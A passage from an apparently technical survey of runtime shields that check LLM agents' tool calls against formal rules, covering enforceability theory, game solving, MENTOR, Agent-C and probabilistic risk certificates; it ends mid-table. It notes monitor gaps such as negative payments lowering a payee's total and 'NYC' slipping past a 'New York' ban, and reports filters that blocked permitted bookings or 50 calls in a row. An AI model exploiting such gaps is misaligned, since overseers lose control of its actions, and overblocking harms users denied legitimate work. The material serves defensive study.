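In 2021, Léo Exibard, Emmanuel Filiot and Ayrat Khalimov studied games whose rules compare stored numbers by size. If both players choose natural numbers, no algorithm can determine in every case who wins, even when the automaton that expresses the rules is deterministic. If one player can choose only from a finite list, an algorithm can determine the winner in exponential time. This second case fits a shield that can only permit or block, while the agent and the environment choose the data. But these automata compare numbers without adding them, so the result doesn't cover R3.

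### Running a monitor is cheap

The undecidable entries in the table apply to analysis done before the agent runs. Enforcing R3 during a run takes one lookup, one addition and one comparison. Even with a million payees, a balanced search tree finds a payee's total in about 20 comparisons.

As before, the monitor must use the account number that the transfer tool will use and count payments that end in a timeout. It must also reject negative amounts, or the agent could lower Anna's total by submitting a payment of −600 to her.

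Ray models monitors like this one using finite control states, a fixed number of registers and a separate set of counters for each key, such as a payee. The model includes counters because registers alone can't count, and restricts them because unrestricted counters make analysis impossible. For a daily cap, the key is the payee and the date, which a trusted clock attaches to the call. Each new day creates new keys with totals of 0, so the monitor never has to reset a counter.

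The transitions may also depend on a fixed list of predicates whose answers the theory takes as correct. Relative to these predicates, Ray proves that a deterministic filter of this kind can enforce a rule exactly if and only if

- at least one run obeys the rule,
- the rule is a safety property,
- an automaton of the same kind recognises the finite sequences of calls that have not yet broken the rule.

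If such an automaton exists, the filter runs it alongside the agent and blocks every call that would lead to a bad state. Conversely, any filter that enforces the rule can be turned into such an automaton, which runs the filter on a sequence of calls and rejects the sequence as soon as the filter blocks or changes one. This automaton accepts every sequence that obeys the rule, because an exact filter leaves compliant calls alone, and rejects all others, because the filter has to stop the first violation.

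The automata that a policy language can express therefore determine which rules its filters can enforce exactly. Letting a filter replace one call with another doesn't add to the rules it can enforce exactly.

Ray's filter checks only one step ahead and solves no game. That is enough in this model because blocking a call can never break a rule. But suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant must pay every invoice on the day it accepts it. If Anna has already received 600 and the assistant accepts her invoice for 700, it must break either the new rule or R3. To prevent this, a shield has to block the acceptance, before any payment is due, which requires solving a game that involves the totals.

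### Can a rule ever block anything?

A company that writes many rules will want to know whether any of them is useless because of a mistake, such as a condition that can never hold. Ray shows that this is undecidable for a language with two global counters that a rule can increase, decrease and test for zero.

The proof uses Minsky machines, simple programs with two counters and three kinds of instruction:

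- add 1 to a counter and go to another instruction;
- if a counter is 0, go to one instruction, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to another;
- halt.

Minsky machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether one halts. Ray turns a Minsky machine into a rule for an agent with two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each "tick" executes one instruction, and reaching the halt instruction breaks the rule. The "safe" action permanently ends the simulation, so at least some runs obey the rule. The rule can block an action if and only if the machine halts. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the filter executes only one instruction per call.

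For a more limited language, Ray gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial space, although it may take exponential time. This language allows registers with equality tests, counters for each key and a fixed set of global counters, under these restrictions:

- Counters never go down.
- A condition compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the call, with a constant.
- A call that names a key can read and change only that key's counters.
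- The different parts of the rule set don't refer to one another.

R3 satisfies all of them, as do rules that require a login before access or forbid sending after the user revokes permission.

Two steps make the analysis finite. First, a total that has passed the cap can never return below it, so all totals above 1,000 can share one value. The algorithm replaces a total n by min(n, C + 1), where C is the largest constant in any comparison, which leaves 1,002 values for R3. Second, the analysis needs to track only one payee, because a run that breaks the cap for Anna still breaks it after all calls that name other payees are deleted. Analysing R3 for infinitely many payees therefore takes a single counter with 1,002 values, although no finite-state filter can enforce R3 exactly. Ray gives the proof on paper and supplements it with a program that exhaustively checks small cases, with caps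 of up to three.

The ban on comparing counters with each other is essential. If a rule could compare two growing totals, a and b, the difference a − b would act as a counter that can also go down. Increasing a raises it, increasing b lowers it, and checking whether a = b tests it for zero. Two such pairs are enough to build a Minsky machine again.

### Turning arithmetic into yes-or-no statements

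When a shield does have to solve a game with numbers, it may be possible to remove the numbers first. LTL modulo theories extends LTL by allowing statements such as y ≤ x, called literals, in place of simple events. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, use this example:

G [ (x < 2 → X (y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y ≤ x) ]

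In each round, the environment chooses a whole number x and the system responds with a whole number y. If x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 in the next round. If x is at least 2, y must not exceed x in the current round.

The translation, called Boolean abstraction, replaces x < 2 by s₀, y > 1 by s₁ and y ≤ x by s₂:

G [ (s₀ → X s₁) ∧ (¬s₀ → s₂) ]

As before, an extra formula has to exclude the impossible combinations. Worked out in full for each kind of x, the combinations that the system can produce are:

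| Environment's choice | y > 1 and y ≤ x | y > 1 and y > x | y ≤ 1 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 1 and y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x ≥ 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the translated game, the environment chooses a row and the system chooses a column marked "yes" in that row. The system can win by choosing "y > 1 and y ≤ x" when x ≥ 2 and "y > 1 and y > x" otherwise. It can carry out this strategy with actual numbers by playing y = 2 in every round.

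The translation doesn't change who wins. Every x belongs to exactly one row, and for every "yes" in that row some y produces the corresponding combination, so a winning strategy for either game can be converted into one for the other.

If the rule required y < x instead of y ≤ x, the environment could play x = 1 and then x = 2. In the second round, y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2. No whole number satisfies this, so no shield would exist. Without the extra formula, the translated game would wrongly appear winnable, because the system could declare both statements true. If y could be a real number, y = 1.5 would work, so whether a shield exists also depends on the kind of number.

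The method requires an algorithm that can decide logical formulas of the form "there are values x such that, for all values y, ...". Such algorithms exist for linear arithmetic on whole or real numbers.

The finished controller has three components. The first finds the row for the current x, the second is a finite-state controller that chooses a column, and the third computes a suitable y. Rodríguez and colleagues generate the third in advance as an ordinary function. Calling an SMT solver in every round would be less predictable, because it might not finish in time or might return different values for the same query.

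### From a controller to a shield

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* uses the translation to build two kinds of shield. One follows a single winning strategy and overrides the agent whenever the agent's value falls in a different column, even if that value is safe. For example, suppose x = 5 and the previous round does not constrain y. If the strategy requires "y > 1 and y ≤ x", the shield overrides y = 0, although the rule permits it. The other uses the full winning region and accepts any column from which the system can still win. It interferes less but takes longer to compute.

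Leaving out rows has a similar effect. With x ≤ 0, the system has every option it has with x = 1, plus one more, so the environment gains nothing by choosing x ≤ 0. Removing the row for x ≤ 0 speeds up the computation without changing whether a shield exists. But the shield then treats x = 0 like x = 1 and may override a harmless y = 1.

When the shield has to change a value, it can choose the nearest safe one. If the previous x was 1, the current x is 5 and the agent proposes y = 9, the shield can return y = 5.

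The researchers compared their method on 13 specifications with an earlier one by Wu and colleagues, which handles only linear arithmetic on real numbers. The new method took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to compute a safe output, compared with 0.557 for the earlier one. Finding the output closest to the agent's proposal took about 0.17 milliseconds. These figures measure the speed of finished shields, not how long synthesis takes for a large rule set.

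### Running totals inside the game

In this logic, a literal compares values from the same round, so it cannot add up payments. An engineer can get around this by combining a monitor with the finite game. The monitor keeps the totals and supplies the current payee's total as an input called spent. R3 then becomes

G (spent + amount ≤ 1000),

which has a single literal. MENTOR similarly leaves arguments to a solver that runs alongside the agent.

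This combination is sound because the game allows for every possible value of `spent`. For R3 alone it is also exact, since the shield can block a payment that is too large. It works badly for the rule about paying invoices on the same day. The game doesn't model how payments change the totals, so it has to allow for the possibility that the cap is exhausted when any payment falls due, and the shield would therefore refuse every invoice.

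A more expressive logic can describe how totals change. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2021) uses a logic with variables that keep their values between rounds and can be updated, as in x ← x + i. In the paper's example, x must stay at or above 0 and below 100. The environment chooses i from 0 to 4, and the system either adds it to x or subtracts it. A simple solution subtracts whenever x − i ≥ 0 and adds otherwise. The condition x − i ≥ 0 doesn't appear in the rule, and no correct program can be written using only the predicates that appear there.

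Their method therefore finds new predicates as it goes along. It is a form of counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Replace every arithmetic statement by a yes-or-no input that the environment controls, and solve the resulting game.
2. If the system wins, convert its strategy into a program.
3. If the environment wins, use an SMT solver to check whether its strategy is possible in real arithmetic.
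4. If the check finds no inconsistency, the rule cannot be satisfied. Otherwise add an assumption or a new predicate and repeat.

For instance, the environment might move from x ≥ 5 to x < 5 after an update that adds 1. The solver finds this impossible, so the method adds an assumption that excludes it. Adding 1 can take x from below 0 to at least 0, but if x is a whole number, this happens only from x = −1, so the method adds the predicate x ≥ −1.

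Maderbacher and Bloem prove that synthesis for this logic is undecidable, so the loop may run forever, although it solved several examples. A company might also want a single program that works for every possible value of the cap. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) show in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* that synthesis with such a parameter can be undecidable even when it is decidable for each particular value.

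### Fixed-width numbers for a robot

Limiting every number to a fixed count of bits makes synthesis decidable again, because only finitely many values remain. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated four-legged robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each instruction into a 17-bit word that specifies which feet touch the ground, the gait, the speed and a few other movements. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. Even "Let's dance like a kangaroo" becomes a valid word, which the shield checks against rules such as "speed at most 3 on slippery ground".

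Together, the two words have 2³⁷ combinations, about 137 billion. Rules about single bits would be hard to read and wouldn't scale, so Rodríguez and Sánchez write the rules as arithmetic on whole words and use Boolean abstraction.

They tested four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario:

| Source of the instructions | Violations without a shield | Violations with the shield |
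|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Language model as planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, with explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

The construction guarantees the zeros if the shield's readings are correct. A real robot has noisy sensors, and Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the move to hardware as ongoing work. The shield took 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

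The explanations had a clearer practical benefit. In a separate test with longer runs, they reduced the average number of repeated unsafe proposals from 42 to 17. However, the shield also reduced the average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08 in a test with vague or nonsensical instructions.

Fixed widths help less with payments. If account numbers have 64 bits, the number of payees is finite, but an exact finite-state shield for R3 still needs at least one state for each possible payee, which is more than 10¹⁹ states. A monitor that keeps a table of totals needs only one entry for each payee who has received money that day.

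## Solving for the shield

A monitor with a table of totals can enforce R3, so the game can leave out transfers. R1 and R2 need so little memory that a person can solve their game on paper.

### R1 and R2 by hand

The abstract state needs two bits. One records whether the employee has confirmed, and the other whether the assistant has read a confidential file. Together they give four live states, in which both rules still hold. A fifth state, "broken", stands for every violation.

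The alphabet has eight letters: read public, read confidential, ask, delete in /prod, delete elsewhere, mail inside, mail outside, and halt, which ends the session. We assume every file has a reliable label that α can look up before the read, and that one confirmation lasts for the whole session.

Only two letters can lead from one live state to another. "Read confidential" sets the second bit. "Ask" sets the first bit if the employee says yes, so it has two possible successors until the employee confirms. Four states and eight letters make 32 pairs, and four of these lead straight to "broken":

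| Confirmed | Confidential file read | Letters that break a rule | Letters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | delete in /prod | 7 |
| yes | no | none | 8 |
| no | yes | delete in /prod, mail outside | 6 |
| yes | yes | mail outside | 7 |

The standard algorithm works backwards from the violations:

1. Let W be the set of all live states.
2. Remove a state from W if every letter has at least one successor outside W.
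3. Repeat step 2 until W stops shrinking. The result is Win.
4. In each state z of Win, permit every letter a with Post(z, a) ⊆ Win.

Here, halting never breaks a rule, so every live state has a safe letter and step 2 removes nothing. Win contains all four live states, and the shield forbids only the four pairs in the table. A filter that checked only one step ahead would forbid the same pairs.

Now suppose the alphabet has only one letter per tool: read, ask, delete and mail, plus halt. The shield still receives the employee's answers but not the files' labels, so it has to treat every file as confidential, and the second bit now means "has read a file". There are 20 state-letter pairs. The shield again forbids four of them, which are delete in the two states without a confirmation and mail in the two states after a read.

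The number is the same, but this shield is much stricter. One look at the canteen menu blocks all later mail, even to colleagues.

### A deletion that happens later

The shield must look ahead once a call can have a delayed effect. For example, suppose the assistant also has a tool that schedules a deletion, represented by the new letter "schedule in /prod". The system carries out the deletion at the end of the next step, whatever the assistant does in that step. R1 applies to this deletion too. A third bit records whether a deletion is pending, so there are now eight live states.

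Step 2 removes a state in which a job is pending and the employee hasn't confirmed, because every letter has an unsafe successor. This holds whether or not the assistant has read a confidential file. If the assistant reads a file or sends an email, the job runs and breaks R1. The same happens if it halts, because the job runs without the assistant. If the assistant asks the employee, a yes arrives in time to satisfy R1, but after a no the job still runs and breaks R1.

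On the next pass, the letter "schedule in /prod" leads from the unconfirmed states without a pending job to a state the algorithm has just removed. The states without a pending job still have other safe letters, so they stay in W. Win ends up with six states, and the shield blocks scheduling until the employee confirms. The scheduling call deletes nothing and breaks no rule, but once it goes through, the shield can no longer prevent the violation.

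The soundness proof assumed that a blocked call changes nothing, so a shield could always fall back on blocking every call. A pending job violates this assumption, so the shield needs at least one safe letter in every state it can reach. Kim and colleagues call such a shield proper and check for this property before deployment.

A tool that cancels pending jobs would provide a safe letter only if the shield can call it. A shield that can only block actions can't make the assistant cancel the job, and the assistant might halt or take too long. The model must therefore include halting as a move that the shield can't prevent, and the shield must still block the scheduling call.

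### When no shield exists

If the starting state isn't in Win, the rules are unrealizable, meaning that the environment can break them whatever the shield does. This happens if another program schedules an unconfirmed deletion just before the session starts. The rules are still satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible run obeys them. The employee might say yes in time, but the shield can't rely on that.

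A coarse alphabet can also make rules unrealizable. Suppose the company requires the assistant to answer any customer's question about opening hours within two steps, one to read the file and one to reply. Suppose also that the shield can make these calls itself if the assistant doesn't. If the alphabet contains only tool names, reading the file blocks the reply, so the game has no winning shield.

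With the eight letters, a shield exists because the file is public, but the shield has to block every confidential read from the start. Otherwise a customer could ask for the opening hours after the assistant had read the salary table, and R2 would then forbid a reply.

If the duty also covers questions whose answers appear only in confidential files, R2 forbids the required reply however finely the alphabet divides the calls. The rules themselves then conflict, and the company has to change one of them.

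Counterexample-guided refinement can help tell the two cases apart. The engineer looks for a real call that defeats the environment's winning strategy. In the first case, the strategy relies on "read" possibly opening a confidential file, which read_file("/public/hours.txt") never does, so splitting the letter removes the conflict. In the second case, every file with the answer is confidential, so no call defeats the strategy. Failing to find such a call doesn't prove that the conflict is real. Losing the abstract game doesn't prove that the real one is lost, because a sound abstraction guarantees only that a shield that wins the abstract game is safe in reality.

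Boolean abstraction is more informative here because it preserves the winner in both directions. If the translated game has no shield, the original formulas conflict. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* uses this to produce short explanations of the conflict. The method writes out the rule for k steps and asks a solver whether

∃ x₀, …, x₍ₖ₋₁₎ ∀ y₀, …, y₍ₖ₋₁₎ : the rule is violated,

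where the environment chooses the x values and the system the y values. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until the solver finds an answer. For the earlier rule that required y < x, it finds nothing at k = 1 and returns x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2 at k = 2. An engineer can read these two numbers much more easily than a complete strategy in the form of an automaton.

Sometimes the environment has to react to what the system does. In another example, with whole numbers, the rule has four parts:

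- If x < 5, then y > 9 three steps later.
- If 5 ≤ x < 10, then in the next step y > 9 if y is negative now, and y ≤ 9 otherwise.
- If 10 ≤ x ≤ 15, then y < x.
- If x > 15, then y > x.

With a fixed sequence of inputs, the environment needs four steps to force a violation. It plays x = 0 and, three steps later, x = 10, at which point y would have to be above 9 and below 10. If the environment can react to y, it needs only two steps. It first plays x = 7. If y is negative, it then plays 10, which leads to the same contradiction. Otherwise it plays 18, and y would have to be at most 9 and above 18.

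Fixed sequences of environment moves are easier to understand than strategies that react, but some unrealizable rules have no such sequence. Every unrealizable safety rule in this logic has a reacting strategy of some length, though a search limited to k steps may miss it. The researchers know of no earlier work that explains why a shield over infinite data cannot exist. Their explanations show how the environment wins, but the engineer still has to decide which rule or assumption to change.

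### From a manual to a game in MENTOR

MENTOR builds a running shield from a manual in plain English. Three language-model agents share the translation. A translator turns the manual and the tool schemas into LTL formulas and constraints on arguments. An evaluator writes test runs and labels each one compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then compares these labels with the results of checking the runs against the formulas. It reports every disagreement to the translator, which can revise the formulas or contest the label by citing the manual. An orchestrator settles the remaining disputes. The loop ends when formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

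Anand and colleagues say that agreement doesn't prove the formulas correct. If the translator and the evaluator misread a sentence in the same way, the comparison shows no disagreement.

The quality of the translation also depends on the model that does it. Claude Opus 5 did the translation for the main experiments. With its formulas, an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 64% of tasks in the "operations" domain in all three attempts, compared with 34% with Claude Sonnet's formulas. But on retail tasks, the agent did slightly better with Sonnet's formulas, solving 46% against 39%.

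Each position in MENTOR's game stores what the formulas still require of the rest of the run. The agent picks a tool, the environment picks an outcome, and the game moves to the next position. Solving the game identifies unsafe tools and "progressing" tools, which help fulfil an open duty. If the user has asked for a flight, the agent has a duty to book one, so the call "done", which ends the task, is unsafe until the booking succeeds.

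Marking progress addresses a common problem with filters that only block, which is that they can keep the agent from finishing its task. In one task, a user asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, DynaGuard, a language model that judges tool calls, blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual.

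For arguments, MENTOR uses the SMT solver Z3. The constraint on business class is

class = business → business_allowed,

where business_allowed is true only if the user has given an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. When a call violates a constraint, the solver looks for permitted values, and MENTOR suggests the corrected call, such as the same flight in economy. Since the game contains only tools, it can't foresee a duty that no permitted arguments will fulfil. The rule about paying invoices on the same day would expose this gap.

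### Text, messages and tokens

Another language model, the labeller, translates text into facts for the shield. Before the first call, it turns the user's request into an artificial call such as request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false). When a tool returns free text, the labeller assigns the text one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list, or assigns none.

The shield can help or harm depending on the labeller. In the domain "Sneaky Sasquatch", where the agent treats patients, Qwen3 solved 80% of tasks in all three attempts with GPT-4.1 as the labeller. With open-weight labellers without special training, it solved at most 7%, far fewer than without a shield. With a small labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it solved 68%. The choice of labeller made little difference on retail tasks.

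MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The prompt shield blocks the call and returns a message that quotes the relevant rule and suggests a call. The token shield also changes the probabilities with which the model picks each token of a tool call:

- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names or completes an unsafe argument value;
- p + η · b, if the token continues a progressing call;
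- p, otherwise.

Here, p is the original probability and η is 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows at every step where the agent ignores the suggestion. MENTOR then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are harmless separately can be unsafe together.

The token shield needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers usually don't give. It mainly helped Llama 3.1, the weakest agent in the tests. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check the food supplies before giving a patient milk. It repeated the blocked call despite the prompt shield's advice, but completed the task with the token shield. Stronger agents usually did better with messages.

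### MENTOR's results

The main tests used MANTRA, a benchmark that the same researchers built. The table gives the Qwen3-based agent's average success rate over five runs per task. Progent, one of the baselines, has a language model write and update the constraints while the agent runs.

| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
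| Operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

The gains varied across agents. With the larger Qwen3.6, AgentSpec scored 84% on operations and MENTOR's prompt shield scored 79%, a difference within the margin of error. AgentSpec's rules came from MENTOR's translation loop, so this comparison mainly tests how the two systems enforce rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 67% on airline runs with or without the shield.

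Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent solved a task in all five runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the prompt shield raised this rate from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentOrca, the rate for Qwen3 rose from 37% to 80% in banking and from 23% to 92% in healthcare. These scores combine compliance with completion, so they don't show how many failed runs broke a rule.

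A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check arguments. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs counted as successes registered patients with data that contradicted the agent's own lookups. None of the successful runs with the prompt shield did this.

### Which conditions MENTOR meets

MENTOR checks every call before the tool runs, using only the call and earlier results, as C1 requires. But many rules apply to a particular entity, such as a route or a patient, and MENTOR skips those rules when it can't identify the entity from the call's arguments. A sound map would assign such a call the catch-all letter. MENTOR also ignores only case and leading or trailing spaces when it compares names, so a ban on flights to "New York" doesn't cover "NYC".

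For C2, the environment can choose among the outcomes that the formulas describe, but the game doesn't include side effects that no response reveals. C3 depends on language models for both the formulas and the labels, and an error in either can hide a violation. For C4, MENTOR runs the call it has checked, but a fact from an earlier result, such as the lack of economy seats, may be out of date by then.

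The shield gives weaker guarantees for duties than for prohibitions. In the MANTRA tests, MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls, even if a duty was still open. No shield can guarantee a booking if the airline refuses every request. The paper's overview defines a call as safe if a compliant run still exists after it, which is weaker than requiring that the agent can guarantee compliance whatever the environment does. MENTOR also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user outside tool calls.

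### Agent-C: a solver in place of a game

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use no game at all. In their system, Agent-C, engineers write rules with words such as Before, After and Forall. One rule for a shop requires that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer successfully, and that this customer must own the order. Agent-C applies the rules while the model is writing a call:

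1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks each argument's type.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C queries the current state of the tools, for example to find out who owns the order.
3. It combines the rules, the run so far and the proposed call into one formula and asks Z3 whether any continuation satisfies it.
4. If Z3 finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the text of the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again.

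If Z3 times out, Agent-C also rejects the call, which is the safe choice. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error that has no effect on the tools. With commercial models, it can't delete part of a call, so it resends the whole prompt.

Step 3 tests satisfiability, whereas solving a game shows whether the shield can win against every response. In the delayed-deletion example, a satisfiability check would let the assistant schedule the job, because the employee might still say yes in time. The difference doesn't matter for rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order", where refusing a call is always safe.

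Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves at least one compliant continuation, and that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The second result doesn't cover runs that end in an error state, which can happen when a duty is unfulfilled. They also assume that no other process changes the tools' state, which is a strong assumption for a shared database.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

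| Filter | Retail runs within the policy | Retail tasks completed | Airline runs within the policy | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, Agent-C raised compliance from 93.0% to 100% on retail tasks and from 70.0% to 100% on airline tasks. Task completion, which also required obeying the policy, rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious user, the model caused the harm the user intended in 29.4% of runs without a filter and in none with Agent-C.

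The summary of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* on the ICLR 2026 website gives lower completion rates for Sonnet than the first version of the paper. Averaged over both domains, completion rises from 66.1% to 69.3% in the summary and from 71.8% to 75.2% in the first version. The gain is about the same, and the compliance figures are identical.

With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per model run when it could go back within a call, compared with 257 when it had to restart from the prompt. Its completion rate was also higher, at 42.1% compared with 36.5%. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

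If the compliance score uses the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces, the proof predicts 100%, and the score can't reveal a mistake in translating the policy into those rules. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the plain-English policy. On retail tasks, the smallest agent then reached 100% compliance and 42.1% completion, the same as with handwritten rules. Sonnet's rules weren't identical to the handwritten ones and tended to contain unnecessary checks.

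No experiment has compared MENTOR with Agent-C directly. Anand and colleagues say they left Agent-C out because its code was not yet available. The two sets of results come from different benchmarks and agents, so they don't show which system works better.

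## Testing the abstraction on logs and live agents

Solving a game assumes that φ, α and the lists of successors are correct. An engineer can check them against logs of past runs and a live agent. Baheri and Wei describe an unusually explicit procedure for this. They compute an upper limit on the probability that a run ends in harm, rather than asking whether a shield always wins.

### The model and its assumptions

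The abstract states are the combinations of yes-or-no facts described earlier. The agent's calls fall into a finite number of types, which correspond to letters because they can distinguish classes of arguments. One type, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the run, and the shield always permits it.

Each possible next state s′ has a probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the current state s and the call type a. The model rests on four assumptions:

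- The next abstract state depends on the history h only through the current abstract state: P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | φ(h), a). This is the Markov assumption.
- A run that enters an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- HALT is safe from every state that is not already unsafe.
- The probabilities are the same whichever controller makes the call.

The Markov assumption requires more than C2. Suppose the employee confirms 90% of first requests but only 20% of requests that follow a refusal, and φ records only whether the employee has confirmed. C2 holds because "confirmed" and "not confirmed" are possible successors in both cases. But their probabilities depend on whether the employee has already refused, which φ does not record.

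The other assumptions can fail too. One fails in the earlier example, where the scheduled deletion still runs after the assistant halts. The fourth fails if one language model asks for confirmation more persuasively than another.

The engineer also has to supply a set of candidate successors for each state and call type. This set plays the same role as Post, so the logs alone can't supply it.

### A confidence set for each transition

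For a given state and call type, the natural estimate of P is the share of logged calls that led to each successor. The usual error bounds for such shares assume independent observations. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this assumption can fail when a learner sees only abstract states, because hidden differences between the merged states can make observations depend on earlier ones. They instead use martingale bounds, which allow this dependence.

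Baheri and Wei also use a martingale bound. A second problem is that the number of observations depends on what happened during the logged runs. They therefore proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the logs, fix a number n₀ of observations for each pair of state and call type.
2. Use exactly the first n₀ observations of each pair and discard the rest.
3. If a pair has fewer than n₀, allow every probability distribution over its candidate successors.
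4. Otherwise allow every distribution over the candidates whose distance from the observed shares is at most β.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, known as the L₁ distance. The radius is

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) ),

where k is the number of candidate successors, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the confidence sets misses the truth. With only one candidate there is nothing to estimate, so β = 0.

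Take n₀ = 4,000, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, the values for Baheri and Wei's file-system test, and a pair with two candidates. Then (2² − 2) · 96 / 0.05 = 3,840, whose logarithm is 8.25, and

β = √(2 · 8.25 / 4,000) ≈ 0.064.

With two successors, each probability can be off by up to half of this, or 0.032. If the employee confirmed 3,000 of 4,000 requests, the confidence set contains every probability of a yes between 71.8% and 78.2%.

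Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) derive tighter bounds in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, and the improvement is largest when there are many possible outcomes. To use these bounds here, an engineer would first have to show that they also hold for dependent observations.

### The worst-case calculation

Let V_k(s) be the upper limit on the risk of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

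V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set. The first maximum assumes the worst controller and the second the worst probabilities that the logs leave open. The second is easy to compute by moving up to β/2 of probability from the least risky successors to the riskiest.

Suppose 4,000 observations of a call show no harm, but the engineer has listed an unsafe state as a candidate. The only other candidate is the current state. The worst probability of harm is then 0.032 per call, and the recursion becomes

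V_k = 0.032 + 0.968 · V_{k−1}.

This gives a risk of 3.2% for one call, 6.3% for two and 28% for ten. If the company accepts at most 5% over ten calls, the shield has to forbid this call.

About 158,000 harmless observations would lower the limit to 5%. The number is so large because β does not depend on how rare an event is. For an event that never occurred, the Clopper–Pearson bound would need only about 1,500 observations under the Markov assumption. The engineer can also remove the unsafe successor by proving that the tool cannot cause it.

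Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V_T(s₀) is an upper bound on the risk over T calls from the starting state s₀ for every controller behind the shield. Blocked proposals don't count as calls. The engineer can use the same logs to choose the shield, because the confidence sets are valid for all shields at once. But the proof doesn't apply if the engineer changes the predicates after looking at those logs.

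### Checking the certificate against known risks

The first two experiments use a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is an abstract state. The middle 3 × 3 block is unsafe, and the agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one, with moves that slip with probability 0.16. Since Baheri and Wei built the simulation, they know the true probabilities and can calculate the exact worst-case risk.

With risk limited to 10% over 16 moves, a shield built from 12,000 episodes had a certified risk of 7.2% and an exact risk of 0.9%. A controller that always chose the worst permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. Without a shield, the worst controller almost always reaches it.

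One set of logs could have been lucky, so Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each:

| Logged episodes | Datasets with true risk within the certificate | Average certified risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk also stayed below the 10% limit every time. The certificate held for all 100 datasets, which implies with 95% confidence that it holds for at least 97% of such datasets. This is consistent with the guaranteed 95%. The true risk rises with more data because narrower confidence sets let the shield forbid fewer actions.

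The certificates are very conservative, and the fixed number of observations makes them more so. In the first experiment, the shield forbade 50.5% of state-move pairs, but it would have forbidden 25.5% if Baheri and Wei could have used all the data.

### A hazard that the logs don't contain

The file-system sandbox resembles the office assistant more closely. Four predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, has confirmation and has issued a destructive call. The call types are read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. The agent's task is to obtain confirmation and then write to a production file.

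Harm can occur in two ways. The agent can use chmod to enter production without a confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send. The logs contain 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that does neither. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, with a risk limit of 5% over ten calls, and averaged the results over 200 random seeds:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm with an adversarial controller | Pairs forbidden |
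|---|---|---|---|
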